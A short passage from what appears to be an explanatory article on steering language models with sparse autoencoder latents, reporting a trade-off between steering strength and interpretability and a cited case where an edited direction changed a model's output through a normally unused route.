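The researchers then selected latents that, when amplified, strongly changed the model's next-token predictions. This improved steering by about 53 percent over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. A weak link is unsurprising because steering uses the decoder's directions, which the interpretability score doesn't test.

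Even successful steering doesn't show that a latent corresponds to something the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 counterexample by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who edited a direction with two parts. One part tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed information from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using.
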